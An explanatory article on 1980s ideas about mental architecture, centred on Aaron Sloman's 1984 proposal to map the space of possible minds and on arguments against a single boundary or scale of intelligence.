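# Maps of possible minds by architecture in 1980s artificial intelligence and cognitive science

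## What did AI researchers around 1980 mean by the architecture of a mind?

In the early 1980s, a few researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science proposed studying human, animal and machine minds together, as different designs for processing information. They asked which designs are possible, how they differ, and what each lets a creature or machine do. The best-known statement of this proposal is "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher at the University of Sussex who had taken up AI. Cognitive science was then a fairly new name for the work on the mind that psychologists, philosophers, linguists, anthropologists and AI researchers had begun to do together.

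By 1980 philosophers had a theory that a mind depends on its organisation rather than its material, and AI researchers had programs whose organisation anyone could inspect. "Architecture" became the usual word for that organisation.

### One computer, two machines

The architecture of an information-processing system is its lasting organisation: its parts, what each part does, and how the parts pass information and control to one another. Two programs can have different architectures even when they run on the same hardware. In a chess program, one part might keep a description of the board, another list the legal moves, and another score the resulting positions, while a search routine uses all of them to choose a move. An operating system, the software that manages a computer's files, devices and running programs, has a file store, a scheduler that shares out the processor's time, and routines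 that interrupt current work when someone presses a key. The search routine stays in control of the chess program throughout, but the operating system has to let outside events take control at any moment.

Each of the two is a virtual machine, a machine defined by what its software does. The same operating system can run on another maker's computer with different circuits, and to the user it will be the same machine, perhaps a little slower. In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Sloman (1978) counted it among the major insights of computing that a program is not tied to particular hardware. He added that a computer with a suitable translating program is in effect a new computer, which people can program in turn, so a single process may rest on many machines, one beneath another. Two processes can also each be part of the machinery on which the other runs. Sloman thought that psychological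 and physiological processes seem to support each other in this way.

Computer engineers use the word more narrowly, to mean the hardware structure that makes a system programmable (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989, *Symbolic architectures for cognition*). In this sense, a chess program and an operating system running on the same computer share one architecture, the computer's. Rosenbloom later largely reconciled the two uses in *Thoughts on Architecture* (2023). He traced the word from the Greek for a master builder, through computers, to minds, and found the same idea at each stage, a fixed framework that allows some variations and excludes others. In a house, for example, the walls are fixed and the occupant chooses the furniture. A program can also be such a framework if it stays fixed over the period of interest while its data change. A mind then has an architecture to the extent that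 its mechanisms stay fixed while its knowledge and skills change.

### Why anyone could compare a person with a machine

Philosophers had independently separated a mind's organisation from its material. Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain, a belief or a wish because of the job it does in the system it belongs to, whatever that system is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives the example of a mousetrap, which can be anything that traps or kills mice, whether it is made of wood or steel.

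The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a fuller, though simplified, example. It defines pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In people, the firing of certain nerve fibres, the C-fibres, may play this role. Something else could play it in a silicon-based Martian or an android, which would then also be in pain. A rival theory identified each type of mental state with one type of state of the nervous system. On that theory, a creature without a brain like ours seems to share none of our sensations or beliefs, however similar its behaviour and inner organisation, which would rule out comparing the minds of people and machines.

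In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave functionalism a computational form by describing a mind with a table of rules, each of the form "if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I1, it goes into state S2 and produces output O1", or with a similar table that includes probabilities. On this view, someone who believes it will rain is in a state that leads them to pick up an umbrella if they also want to stay dry. This improved on behaviourism, which had tried to explain minds by tendencies to behave and did not account for how one mental state alters the effect of another. But each state in Putnam's table is a state of the whole creature, so the table doesn't separately represent a memory, a set of goals and a visual system that work side by side.

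That gap matters for anyone who wants to compare minds in detail. Two devices can both be mousetraps even if one uses a spring and the other is a cage with a door. Functionalism let philosophers discuss a person, an animal and a robot in the same terms, but someone still had to describe the mechanisms inside each.

Many people in cognitive science went further and held that minds simply are computer programs of certain kinds. A critic in The New York Review of Books thought the main ideological aim of *The Mind's I*, a collection edited by the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, was to spread this theory. The dispute over whether a program could really think or feel continued, but comparing architectures does not require settling it. In his 1978 book, Sloman refused to review the published arguments about thinking machines. He believed the question was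 ultimately an ethical one, about whether people ought to treat robots as they treat each other, or at least as they treat cats and dogs.

### What working programs added

By 1980 AI researchers had programs that differed in how they stored knowledge, chose what to do and shared control among their parts. Sloman (2002) recalled several of them in *AI and the study of mind*, a talk about the early days of the field. The General Problem Solver, by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, repeatedly compared the present situation with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. In Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium, which recognised patterns, many small units looked for their own features at the same time, and a unit above them chose the one with the strongest response. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, of about 1971, took orders in English about toy blocks. It stored much of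 its knowledge as procedures, and the procedures for grammar, for meaning and for the blocks could call on one another while the program was still interpreting a sentence.

Sloman's 1978 book gives further examples. Gerald Sussman's program wrote small programs for stacking blocks, worked out why the early ones failed, and wrote better ones. Sloman's own vision program at Sussex, POPEYE, read words in pictures of overlapping letters made of dots. Because any fragment of such a picture is ambiguous, POPEYE worked on several levels of interpretation at once, so that a guess about a word could help identify a line.

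Writing programs also forced researchers to make their theories explicit. Sloman complained that nearly all psychological theories about abilities such as perception can account for those abilities only if a sympathetic audience fills in many unstated assumptions. A computer does not fill them in, so a program based on an incomplete theory does the wrong thing or does not run.

Still, these programs were only fragments of minds, and they were slow. Freddy, a robot at Edinburgh, learned to put together a toy wooden car, a real feat for the early 1970s. Yet Sloman remembered that it needed ten minutes or more to find the edges and regions in an image of a cup and saucer, and that it could not see and act at the same time. He had claimed that any program can run on any modern computer, with speed as the one exception, and Freddy shows how large that exception was. An animal that saw so slowly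 would not survive long. The virtual machine may be the right level at which to describe a mind, but a design for a creature must also run fast enough on the hardware it has.

### The search for the human architecture

Most writers on the architecture of the mind in these years wanted to find one architecture, the human one. Newell is the most complicated case. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980) he described a broad class of systems that can have and manipulate symbols and can exist in the physical universe. He treated it as a hypothesis that humans belong to this class, so the concept covered much more than people. His work on architecture, however, was about the human mind. Newell and colleagues defined architecture as the fixed structure within which cognitive processing takes place, and listed ten requirements it must meet, including behaving flexibly, operating in real time, using language,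 living autonomously in a social community and having a sense of self. They drew the list from common, scientifically informed knowledge of "human beings in their habitat".

They also had a good reason to focus on human minds. A person's behaviour depends on their goal, knowledge and surroundings as well as their architecture, and if the architecture were perfect, one could predict the behaviour from the other three alone. The architecture's effects show where it falls short, in slips of the tongue, errors of memory, illusions and the time a task takes. Psychologists have a century of such evidence about human beings and very little about anything else. Newell and colleagues conceded that nobody understood the space of all architectures well, and that comparing two of them is extremely difficult because each divides up the world differently.

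One of their two example systems, Act*, came from the psychologist John Anderson, whose 1983 book *The Architecture of Cognition* presented it as a theory of human memory and skill. In the same year the philosopher Jerry Fodor published *The Modularity of Mind*, which divided the human mind into specialised modules for perception and language, each with little access to the rest of what the person knows, and general systems that form beliefs and make plans. Both books are about how the human mind is organised, and neither sets out to chart the alternatives.

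### Sloman's 1978 book

Sloman came to the wider question from philosophy. He studied mathematics and physics in Cape Town, then completed a doctorate at Oxford in 1962 defending some of Kant's ideas about mathematical knowledge. He taught at Sussex from 1964, and around 1969 he met Max Clowes, a computer vision researcher. By Sloman's account, Clowes constantly harangued him to drop his way of doing philosophy and take up programming. Sloman spent 1972–73 among the AI groups at Edinburgh. On his return he founded an undergraduate programme in cognitive studies with Clowes, the philosopher Margaret Boden and the psychologist Alistair Chalmers.

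Sloman wrote *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* as a convert to AI. He claimed that within a few years it would be fair to accuse philosophers who knew nothing of AI of professional incompetence. He expected progress to come from people who took seriously the attempt to design a person. Among AI's aims, he ranked the analysis of possible explanations of intelligent behaviour, in other animals as well as humans, above explaining human abilities and building intelligent artefacts.

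Chapter 6 of the book sketches the organisation of a whole mind. Sloman objected that nobody had a decent theory of how an individual finds the relevant belief in a huge store, or of what happens when motives conflict, beyond the picture of desires as forces of which the strongest wins. Everyday talk hides these problems by assuming that a desire and a relevant belief are enough to explain an action. His sketch therefore has a store of beliefs and knowledge, a store of motives (a subject on which Simon had written in 1967), and a store of resources for action with its own catalogue. An index connects actions with the motives behind them. The sketch also includes temporary structures for work in progress, a central administrator program, programs for perception and monitoring, and others that analyse past events. Sloman counted the environment among the structures of the system, and he insisted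 that the mechanisms need not form a hierarchy. He wanted the design to explain how a single person can use many kinds of knowledge and skill in a flexible and integrated way.

In a later note to the online edition, Sloman contrasted this approach with Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains a system's behaviour by presuming that the system is rational. Sloman asked how the system's parts function. Parts can function well in a system that is not rational, such as an insect or a microbe, so the same questions apply to creatures far simpler than people.

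In chapter 2 of the book, Sloman also argued that science tries to find out what sorts of things are possible, and how, as well as to discover laws, which many scientists and philosophers took to be its aim. A theory explains a range of possibilities by generating them. For example, from the chemist's theory of the bonds that each kind of atom can form, one can work out a very large number of compounds using only a few kinds of bond, including some compounds that nobody has yet made. A computer program explains possible behaviour in the same way. Someone who learns that a machine contains a certain routine learns how it can do something, but not what it will usually do, since that depends on when the routine runs and in what surroundings.

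Sloman held that a good explanation of possibilities must be definite about what it rules out, account for fine detail, and not assume the ability it explains. A theory that explains the mind by a soul with all the mind's powers makes this last mistake. A good explanation should also not allow too many possibilities. If a theory implies that something is possible and repeated searches find no instance, the theory becomes less credible, but Sloman did not count it as refuted. Critics focused on this point.

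Hofstadter (1980) reviewed Sloman's book at length in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. According to Sloman, the review criticised chapter 2. The philosopher Stephen Stich also criticised the chapter in a 1981 review. More than thirty years later, Sloman was still answering the objection that explanations of possibilities cannot belong to the core of science if no observation could show them to be false.

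The objection applies to every later attempt to map possible minds, because such a map consists largely of claims that particular designs could exist. Sloman gave part of an answer in the book. Researchers can refute the claim that a design produces a certain behaviour without observing nature, either by running the program or by proving that it cannot do what its author promised. Many theories fail this test, but it shows only whether a design would work, not whether a bee, a chimpanzee or a person has it. Sloman acknowledged this limit when he wrote that one can never establish that a scientific explanation is correct, only compare it with its rivals.

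## What did Aaron Sloman propose in 1984, and which differences between minds did he list?

Sloman's 1978 sketch of a whole mind described a single design, close to a person's. His 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, discussed how designs differ across people, animals and machines. It appeared in *The Mind and the Machine* (1984), a volume edited by the philosopher Steve Torrance that grew out of the Second Anglo-French Philosophy Colloquium, held in April 1983.

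Sloman was at Sussex in 1984. Ball's *The Book of Minds* (2022), a survey for general readers, places him at the University of Birmingham, but he moved there later, and Sussex was still issuing his research papers in 1989. Wyatt, Petters and Hogg, in *From Animals to Robots and Back*, a collection in his honour, list Sussex, Birmingham and Edinburgh among the places where he worked.

The quotations below from Sloman's 1984 paper come from Ball. The outline of his programme draws on Ball's account and on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's summary in *The Universe of Minds* (2014).

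### The differences he began with

"Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," Sloman wrote. He listed differences between individual adults, which he called obvious; between adults, children of various ages and infants; between cultures; and between humans, chimpanzees, dogs, mice and other animals. He added that machines differ from all of these and from one another. Ball quotes him as saying that two computers from the same production line "can have very different characteristics if fed different programs".

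Only some of these are plainly differences of architecture. Two adults may have all the same mechanisms and differ only in what they know, want and have practised. The difference between infants and adults is harder to classify. If a child gains mechanisms it lacked at birth, such as a way of holding a plan in mind while doing something else, then a person passes through several architectures while growing up, but if the child gains only knowledge, the architecture stays the same.

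Cultural differences between minds can be differences of architecture as well as knowledge. A culture with writing lets its members store calculations outside their heads when they are too long to remember. In 1978 Sloman had counted the environment among the structures of the mind, so on his own terms a notebook could be part of someone's architecture.

The two computers are the clearest case because their hardware is the same, yet one may be playing chess while the other manages files for twenty users. They differ in the virtual machines they run. Sloman later described his 1978 book as mainly about the importance of virtual machines, and most of the explanations in the 1984 paper rely on them.

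It matters which differences between minds count. If a single differing fact makes two minds distinct, as Yampolskiy assumes, then there are infinitely many minds. He proves this in two ways. The first proof starts with a mind whose favourite number is N. A copy of that mind could have N + 1 as its favourite number, a copy of the copy could have N + 2, and so on forever. The second proof uses differences in speed. One mind pauses for a nanosecond after every step of its computation, the next pauses for two nanoseconds, and so on.

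Both proofs work, but we learn little from them about how minds differ, because every mind in the first series has the same architecture and the minds in the second differ only in how long they wait. Sloman was looking for larger divisions, where a system gains or loses a whole class of abilities.

### A neutral name for the things to be compared

Sloman used the term "behaving system" so that he could compare a person with a thermostat without first deciding whether either had a mind. The term covers people, animals and machines, including ones that nobody has built and that never evolved. The space of possible minds is the full range of these systems and the differences between them.

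Sloman paired the neutral term with a proposal to stop looking for "one major boundary between things with and without minds". He thought there were many boundaries, or discontinuities, and Ball quotes his conclusion that the space "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". He therefore also rejected the view that minds vary continuously along a single scale.

Sloman objected to the single boundary partly because of how words like "understand" are used. He held that the ordinary concept of understanding covers a complex cluster of abilities, and that different people, animals and machines may have different parts of it. A program might answer questions about a story but be unable to say what one of its characters would do next. Whether it really understands the story depends on which abilities are essential, and people have never had to decide that to use the word in everyday life.

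He later made a similar point about consciousness. People can recognise clear cases of a conscious creature without knowing what "conscious" means in unclear ones. When a foetus winces, one observer may see a sign of pain and another a reflex. Watching more foetuses wince won't bring them to agree, because they disagree about what would count as evidence.

A good reason not to give up the boundary altogether is that someone has to decide whether to give an anaesthetic, and a long list of similarities between a foetus and an adult doesn't show which of them matter. Sloman's proposal can inform that decision by showing in detail what a creature can do, but someone still has to choose which abilities deserve protection.

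The term "behaving system" also needs a limit, or it will include rivers and planets. Yampolskiy considers only minds that can actively interact with their environment and with other minds, which excludes "what a rock is thinking". He presents his paper as a further step towards Sloman's goal, but one of his procedures relies on a line between minds and other things, which Sloman wanted to do without. The procedure goes through the whole numbers in turn, treats each as the code of a program, and keeps those that encode a mind, so it needs a test for being a mind. Yampolskiy acknowledges that Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out a general method for deciding such questions about what an arbitrary program does. He suggests stopping the test after a fixed time. Someone following Sloman could skip the test and ask what each program can do and how.

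### What each system can do, and how it does it

Sloman divided the work into a survey and an explanation. The survey classifies the abilities of different behaving systems, describing each sort of mind by what it can and cannot do. The explanation relates those abilities to the virtual machines that produce them. Yampolskiy labels the two levels "descriptive" and "exploratory", but the second label understates the purpose of the explanation, which is to account for what the survey finds.

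Sloman's survey includes behaviour that nobody can see from outside. His examples, as quoted by Ball, are recognising a face, solving a problem and appreciating a poem. Sloman counted such inner processes among the things to be explained and looked for the mechanisms behind them, so the label "behaviourism" fits the paper badly, although Ball describes it as a blend of computer science and behaviourism.

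Including inner behaviour makes the survey harder. Two systems might both recognise faces, for example. One compares the pattern of light and dark in an image with stored photographs and reports the nearest match. The other finds the eyes, nose and mouth, works out how the head is turned, and can also tell where the person is looking. Both give the right name for a good photograph taken from the front. A survey that recorded only "recognises faces" would group them together, and only further tests, with the head turned or half the face in shadow, would separate them. A researcher already needs some idea of the mechanisms to choose those tests, so the survey and the explanation have to be developed together, with each used to correct the other.

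The explanation is useful because a single mechanism accounts for many abilities. Consider two animals that leave a nest, search for food, and go straight home. One keeps a running record of the direction and distance of the nest, while the other keeps a map of the places it has passed. On an ordinary day, an observer could not tell them apart. If someone carries both animals a short way to one side before they set off for home, the first walks the distance and direction it has recorded and misses the nest by the length of the move. The second may recognise where it is and correct its course. It can also find a way round a fallen tree, or visit two known feeding places in the shorter order. Someone who knows how the mechanisms differ can work out many differences in behaviour, including some that nobody has looked for yet. Sloman had defended this kind of explanation in 1978.

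No one discipline could do all this. According to Ball, Sloman wanted to involve anthropologists, ethologists (who study animal behaviour), cognitive scientists, computer scientists, philosophers and neuroscientists, among others. Anthropologists and ethologists would contribute most to the survey, and people who build or dissect mechanisms would contribute most to the explanation. Ball thinks these disciplines were too far apart in the 1980s to work together much.

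Sloman kept to this pairing for decades. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), he again asked what many kinds of mind can do and how they do it, and also asked how to reproduce natural minds in artificial systems.

### Where the discontinuities lie

Sloman expected the study to uncover a richly structured space with "not two but many extremes". Ball's examples, given in his own words, are thermostats and engine speed controllers, which hardly anyone would call minds, and the responsive, adaptive behaviour of bacteria and amoebae. He writes that the extremes "might range from" the first kind to the second, which makes them sound like the two ends of a line. That can't be the intended picture, because Sloman had just denied that the space has only one dimension.

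Sloman wanted to find the divisions using "the variety of types of computational mechanisms already explored", and the AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s provided many examples. Five contrasts between such mechanisms are enough to show how a comparison works. The selection of contrasts and the verdicts in the table that follows are illustrations, not Sloman's own list.

One difference between systems is how they represent their surroundings. A mechanical thermostat contains a strip of two metals, back to back, that expand at different rates. As the room warms, the strip bends until it breaks the circuit that runs the heater. The bend represents a single quantity, the temperature. Similarly, in a steam engine's speed governor, a pair of spinning weights swings outward as the engine speeds up and partly closes the steam valve.

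Neither device could represent the fact that a cup is on a saucer. To do that, a system needs one item for the cup, another for the saucer and a relation between them. It also has to distinguish "the cup is on the saucer" from "the saucer is on the cup", which has the same parts. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU did this for toy blocks. Making a thermostat more accurate does not bring it closer to this ability, so the step from quantities to structured descriptions is a discontinuity.

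A number can encode any structure, and Yampolskiy represents each mind by one very long number. But a system can use such a number as a description only if it has operations that take the number apart and find the cup, the saucer and the relation. A thermostat that received the number could only compare it with its setting. The two designs therefore differ in the operations each can perform on what it stores.

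Systems also differ in whether they do one thing at a time or several at once. The General Problem Solver took one step after another, while the feature detectors in Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium all worked at the same time. The Edinburgh robot Freddy could not see and act at the same time, so it could not watch its own hand and correct a movement halfway through. A system can do this if it has one process that moves the hand and another that watches and can interrupt the first.

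The number of processes a computer is running depends on the level of description, even though there seems to be nothing between one process and two. On a computer with one processor, an operating system gives each program a short turn many times a second, so the hardware carries out one instruction at a time while the virtual machine runs many programs at once. Speed also matters, because if the turns come too slowly, a process watching for obstacles will detect one only after the hand has hit it.

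A third contrast is between issuing single commands and storing a plan. A thermostat issues one of two commands, on or off, depending on the temperature. A washing machine stores a series of commands to fill, heat, wash, drain and spin, and some steps may be conditional, such as "if the water is still cold, wait". A system either can or cannot store such a series, but the length of the plan and the number of conditions in it are matters of degree. These contrasts can also vary separately. The washing machine stores a plan, yet it represents the water only by quantities, a level and a temperature. It also cannot make its own plan, as the General Problem Solver could, so "stores plans" covers at least two abilities, storing a plan and making one.

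The washing machine cannot alter its plan, whereas Gerald Sussman's block-stacking program could improve the small programs it had written. A system that changes its own instructions needs to store them, and it needs further instructions for working on them. The difference between changing instructions and changing data is not always clear. A chess program that keeps a record of past games and consults it will play differently next month although its instructions are the same, so one can say that only its data have changed. In a nervous system, learning alters the connections between cells and there is no separate list of instructions, so it is hard to say where data end and program begins.

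Finally, some systems keep track of their own states. A thermostat measures the room's temperature but nothing about itself. An operating system records how much memory is free and how long each program has waited, and uses this to schedule what runs next. A person can notice that they have read a page without taking it in, and reread it.

There is a sharp difference between having no self-monitoring and having some, but systems that have it differ by degree, and no system can monitor itself completely. A record that takes up part of a system's memory has fewer possible states than the whole memory, so some different states of the whole must produce the same record. Yampolskiy uses the same kind of counting argument, the pigeonhole principle, to show that there are minds no human could fully understand.

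| Does the system... | Thermostat | Operating system, one processor | Mouse | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| build structured descriptions? | No: it registers one temperature | Yes: folders within folders, tables of running programs | Disputed: a map of its surroundings, or a set of learned turns | Yes: sentences, floor plans, family trees |
| run several processes at once? | No | Disputed: yes for the virtual machine, no for the hardware | Yes: it runs, sniffs and listens together | Yes, though deliberate reasoning goes mostly step by step |
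| store plans? | No: on or off | Yes: lists of commands to run later | Disputed: a plan, or one response after another | Yes |
| change its own instructions? | No | Disputed: it can install changes, but people write them | Disputed: it learns, but perhaps only by adjusting the strength of responses | Yes: for example, by adopting a better method of long division |
| monitor its own states? | No | Yes: free memory, waiting programs | Disputed: it hesitates, which may or may not involve a record of its own doubt | Yes, in part |

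Four of the six disputed cells are for the mouse. The doubts about the mouse are factual, while those about the operating system are about what counts as "several at once" or "its own", since people wrote its code and can read it. In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats in a maze learn something like a map of it, while his opponents thought they learn what to do at each junction. Both accounts predict that a trained rat will run straight to the food, but they make different predictions for when someone blocks the usual path and opens another. Hesitation is just as ambiguous, because a mouse that stops between two doors may have registered that it is unsure, or it may have two habits of almost equal strength.

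A programmer could build one simulated mouse with a map and another with a set of learned turns, and both might get through the maze. Writing programs therefore would not settle the doubts about the real mouse, and experiments on mice would be needed to find out which simulation, if either, resembles it.

### What the paper left for others to do

Sloman described the task of mapping possible minds but did not carry it out. A finished map would have to show which combinations of mechanisms are possible and what each enables a system to do. Decades later, he told Ball that he thought the paper had covered very little of the subject, and in 2022 Ball judged that the mapping had still scarcely begun.

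The five contrasts give a small example of what that would involve. If each has a yes or no answer, there are 32 combinations. But a system that stores no instructions cannot change its own instructions, so the eight combinations with "no" for storing plans and "yes" for changing instructions are impossible. For each of the remaining 24, someone would still have to find out whether a working design exists, how fast it could run, and what it would be good at. Each additional independent contrast doubles the number of combinations. A complete list would soon be too long for anyone to finish, so a useful map would have to consist largely of general rules, like the one that removed the eight.

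The paper also gives no measure of the distance between two minds, although the word "space" suggests one. The simplest measure would count the contrasts on which two systems differ. By that count, the thermostat and the adult human differ on five. Depending on how the disputes are resolved, the mouse differs from the human on zero to four contrasts and the operating system on zero to two, so the operating system could be closer to the human than the mouse is.

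Few people would accept that. The five contrasts leave out hunger, fear, a body, senses and growth, all of which a mouse shares with a person. Adding them would bring the mouse closer, but adding five contrasts about arithmetic and exact recall might favour the operating system again. The count depends on who draws up the list. It also gives every difference equal weight, so gaining the ability to store plans counts as much as gaining a second process.

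Yampolskiy quotes a more careful version, Ivan Havel's proposal for an "intelligence space" with an axis for every conceivable ability. Axes for measurable abilities have a scale. Some of the others only give an order from weaker to stronger, and the rest have just two values, present and absent. This is more realistic than a row of yes-or-no answers, and it would suit the results of Sloman's survey, though Havel's axes describe abilities and not the mechanisms behind them. But it has the same problem, because to get one distance from such a mixture, somebody has to decide how many points of measured memory equal one step from weaker to stronger, or the presence of one yes-or-no ability.

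Sloman later argued, in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008), that comparing designs need not produce a number or a complete ranking. An engineer can say exactly how two bridges differ, and what traffic and wind each will withstand, without putting a number on their overall difference. One can compare a mouse and an operating system in the same way if one asks about particular abilities, such as finding a way round a blocked path or stopping one task when another becomes urgent, instead of asking which is more like a human being in general.

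## Why did Sloman reject a single scale of intelligence, and does the rejection hold?

In his 1984 paper, Sloman rejected two common ways of comparing minds. One divides things that have minds from things that don't, so the only question about a new machine is which side it falls on. The other ranks minds on a continuous scale from the thermostat through insects, mice and apes to people, and perhaps on to cleverer machines. Sloman instead expected a space of possible minds with "not two but many extremes" (quoted in Ball).

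Both pictures are still in use. Many people see a dividing line in the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person. An example of the slope is Yampolskiy's suspicion that consciousness is a continuous property that grows with a system's general intelligence, or with something he calls "mindness".

### The argument against a dividing line

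Sloman made his case in a few sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. A single major boundary would have to mark off some property, or package of properties, that all minds have and everything else lacks.
2. The abilities people call mental depend on many different mechanisms, and AI researchers had already built several of them.
3. A system can have one of these mechanisms without the others. A washing machine stores a plan but cannot represent a cup on a saucer.
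4. Each mechanism therefore has its own boundary, and these boundaries cross one another.
5. Anyone who picks one of them as the boundary of mind has made a decision about the word "mind" and has learned nothing new about the systems.

Step 3 is easy to accept for household machines but less obvious for animals, where one mechanism might bring many others with it. Someone who thinks language gave our ancestors planning, self-criticism and long chains of reasoning all at once could accept the first two steps and still believe that one boundary matters far more than the rest.

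Other critics would object that the argument is only about abilities. For them a mind is something that has experiences, and a list of what a system can do doesn't settle whether it has any. Sloman called attempts to divide the world by "the essence of mind, or consciousness" fruitless, but the five steps show only that abilities don't provide a dividing line.

In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) applied the same reasoning to the Turing test. He wrote that a machine might pass it easily and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely or to control a robot's movements. He thought it "just silly" to argue about which test of performance is correct, because scientists and engineers have different goals.

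### The argument against a continuum

His case against the slope can be set out in the same way:

1. On a continuum, one can get from any system to any other by very small changes, each of which makes a very small difference.
2. Some differences between systems are like this. Processing speed is one.
3. Other differences consist in having or lacking a mechanism, with no series of intermediate mechanisms in between.
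4. So the space has gaps.
5. Systems also differ in several respects that vary separately, so even the smooth regions do not lie along one line.
6. A space with several independent directions has extremes in each of them, and therefore many extremes.

In 1996 Sloman gave examples of step 3. One is the move from a system that only reacts immediately to triggers to one that can also compare several possible actions and choose between them before acting. Another is a notation that lets a system nest descriptions to any depth, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the fish".

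The second example is open to challenge because a system could handle one level of nesting, then two, then three, and no physical system has the memory for unlimited depth. In everyday use, a system with a fixed limit of fifty levels would behave just like one with no built-in limit. Sloman allowed for this with the words "in principle". The two systems still differ in design, since the unlimited one has a rule that it can apply to its own results, while the other needs separate provision for each level. An observer may therefore miss a discontinuity that is obvious to someone reading the program.

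The objection that evolution is gradual is weaker, because a small change to a system can make a large difference to its abilities. A programmer can let a routine call itself by adding one line, and a small genetic change might likewise have a large effect on what an animal can do.

Steps 1 to 4 do not refute a single scale, however, because a scale can have gaps and still put everything in one order. A defender of the single scale can accept every discontinuity Sloman names and say that reacting comes first, planning second and language third. To refute the single scale, Sloman needs step 5, the claim that abilities vary separately.

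### Ranking minds without a score

A partial order that compares systems on a list of contrasts makes step 5 exact. Mind A outranks mind B only if A is at least as capable on every contrast and more capable on at least one. If A is ahead on one contrast and B on another, neither outranks the other. Unlike a single score, this rule needs no common unit for memory and planning.

The table gives three invented machines marks out of ten for three abilities. Archive answers questions from a library, Courier delivers parcels across a city, and Porter carries bags around a hospital. Each of the last two columns shows a single score, in which one ability counts for half and the other two for a quarter each.

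| Machine | Recalling facts | Finding a route | Planning | Score if recall counts half | Score if route-finding counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 9 | 1 | 5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Courier | 3 | 9 | 4 | 4.75 | 6.25 |
| Porter | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.75 |

Archive comes first under one set of weights and last under the other. Courier beats Porter under both because it has higher marks for all three abilities. Whenever one system outranks another in the partial order, no choice of positive weights can reverse them. When neither outranks the other, as with Archive and Courier, their order depends on the weights, and therefore on what somebody wants a machine for.

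Even a partial order needs agreement about which end of each contrast is better. Havel assumed that every axis of his "intelligence space" points the same way, with more of the ability further out. That works for memory, but not for some of the contrasts that Yampolskiy attributes to Sloman, such as moving or stationary, where neither end is better in itself. The order can also depend on whether one compares present ability or potential. Sloman pointed out in 1996 that some newborn mammals walk and even run with the herd soon after birth, while a human baby can do neither, although the baby has far more to gain from learning.

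How often can two minds be ranked at all? The following calculation is an illustration and is not Sloman's. Take n yes-or-no contrasts that are independent of one another, and suppose each system has a fifty-fifty chance of a "yes" on each. For any one contrast there are four equally likely cases: both systems have the ability, neither has it, only A has it, or only B has it. Three of the four are compatible with A being at least B's equal. The probability that A is at least B's equal on all n contrasts is therefore (3/4)^n, and the same holds for B against A. Adding the two counts identical systems twice, and these occur with probability (1/2)^n. So the chance that the two can be ranked, counting a tie as a ranking, is

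P(n) = 2(3/4)^n − (1/2)^n

With one contrast, every pair can be ranked. If abilities were independent, the chance that a pair could be ranked would be about 88% with two contrasts, 44% with five, 11% with ten, and less than 1% with twenty.

### A single scale from the same year

In April 1984 the magazine *Analog* published an article on alien minds that did propose one scale for everything. Robert Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, defined the "sentience quotient", or SQ, of a brain or computer as

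SQ = log₁₀(I/M)

where I is the information it can process, in bits per second, and M is its mass in kilograms. A difference of one point means ten times as much processing per kilogram. For the bottom of the scale Freitas imagined a single nerve cell with the mass of the universe that needs the age of the universe to process one bit. For the top he used a limit that the physicist Hans Bremermann had derived from quantum mechanics.

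| System | SQ, as Freitas estimated it |
|---|---|
| The slowest, heaviest brain imaginable | −70 |
| Most plants | about −2 |
| Venus flytrap | about +1 |
| Apple II home computer | +5 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | about +9 |
| Human being | +13 |
| Computer with superconducting switches | +23 |
| Limit set by quantum mechanics | +50 |

The scale avoids the problem of weighting because it measures only the efficiency of the hardware. Freitas worked out the human value from a single nerve cell, which weighs about 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms and handles 1,000 to 3,000 bits a second. Since the number of cells cancels out, animals from insects to mammals all come within several points of the human value, and Freitas accepted that rotifers, honeybees and people have brains of roughly equal efficiency. The way the cells are connected doesn't affect the value either.

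Software does not affect SQ either, so Sloman's two identical computers have the same SQ whatever programs they run. Freitas knew that his quotient sets only an upper limit, and warned that a badly programmed or very small brain with a high SQ could still be very stupid. He nevertheless used it to predict which minds could talk to each other. He suggested that messages across a gap of ten points or more cannot mean much, which implies that humans should find it much easier to converse with a honeybee than with an Apple II.

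Most of Freitas's article is closer to Sloman's approach than the SQ formula is. Freitas writes that an insect or worm has a chain of small brains, each running one part of the body with little central control, whereas vertebrates have a centralised nervous system. He also describes how an octopus waits quietly when food is short, while a hungry mammal would go out and search. The SQ measures none of these differences in organisation.

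The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later made a more serious attempt at a single scale, and Yampolskiy adopts their definition of intelligence. They score a system by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate, and give more weight to environments that a shorter program can produce. This replaces somebody's opinion about which abilities matter with a general rule. But program length depends on the programming language, so changing the language changes the weights and can change which of two systems scores higher. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either. Legg and Hutter showed that one can define a universal scale, but their definition still requires a choice of weights.

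### What if abilities rise and fall together?

The 11% figure depends on the assumption that abilities are independent, which a critic can reject. If systems that are good at one thing are usually good at the rest, most pairs of systems can be ranked, and one number gives most of the information about a system's abilities.

Two systems are much more likely to be rankable if their abilities are correlated. Suppose that half of all systems are strong and half weak, and that a strong system has each of the ten abilities with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1. Each ability is still present in half of all systems, but any two abilities now have a correlation of 0.64. The chance that two random systems can be ranked rises from 11% to about 77%. Most pairs that can't be ranked are of similar strength. A strong and a weak system can be ranked about 90% of the time, but two strong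 systems only 64% of the time.

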